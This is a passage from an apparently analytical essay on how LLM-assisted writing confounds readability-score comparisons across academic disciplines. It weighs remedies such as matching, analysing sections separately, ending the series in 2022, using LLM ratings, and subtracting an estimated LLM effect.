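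Matching also does not address the third premise. Spanish economists and Spanish physicists might use LLMs equally often but ask them for different things. And matching may remove differences that belong in the comparison. If economics papers are harder to read because more of their authors write in a second language, that difficulty still affects their readers.

Analysing sections separately prevents a discipline from looking different just because its papers have long methods sections. It can't help in disciplines whose papers have no standard sections, and a result for one part of a paper may not apply to another. Hubarava and Ineichen compared titles with abstracts and found that trends in the two had changed in the same direction for only 51% of features in quantitative biology and 74% in artificial intelligence. On medRxiv, the trend in the Flesch score turned downward for abstracts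 and upward for titles.

### Stopping the series at 2022

Leaving out everything written since November 2022 is the only remedy that removes almost all LLM use. Rangarajan and Krishnan make a similar proposal for NeurIPS, which would flag abstracts whose readability scores fall below the conference's 2022 median, so that recent papers don't set the standard. But authors could pass the threshold by asking an LLM for shorter words, which would again change how the score relates to the text's difficulty.

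A series that ends in 2022 can't measure current writing, and it can still include LLM text if it uses later revisions of papers. Saad and Ting's astronomy collection holds the latest revision of each paper, so a paper first posted in 2019 and revised in 2024 can contain LLM text. Using the first version of each preprint avoids this. Ending the series in 2022 also doesn't fix older comparability problems, such as the difference between medical and machine learning acronyms.

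### Replacing the instrument or correcting the score

LLM ratings could improve on readability formulas if they track difficulty better, but they also vary with the model used. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven LLMs score the same transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 qualities, such as clarity and uncertainty. On average, the rankings from any two models had a correlation of only 0.52. Averaging across models made the rankings more stable for most qualities, but the level of the scores still depended on which models were included. The results may differ for research papers, but a comparison of two disciplines would still need ratings from the same models. If those models rate LLM-like prose more highly, the ratings would favour the discipline with more AI-assisted papers.

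A more direct approach would be to estimate the effect of LLMs in each discipline and subtract it:

average without LLMs = observed average − β × s

Researchers could measure s by repeating Lin and colleagues' polishing experiment on pre-2022 papers from several disciplines, with instructions that authors in each discipline actually use. This would also test the third premise.

Estimating β would remain difficult. If assistance lowers a score by 10 points, the two estimates of β for biomedical abstracts from 2024 (13.5% and 31%) would give corrections of 1.4 and 3.1 points. An error in the shift s would matter more in a discipline where most papers are assisted. At a prevalence of 80%, using a shift of 7 points when the true shift is 10 would leave the corrected average 2.4 points too low, more than half of the four-point gap in the invented example.
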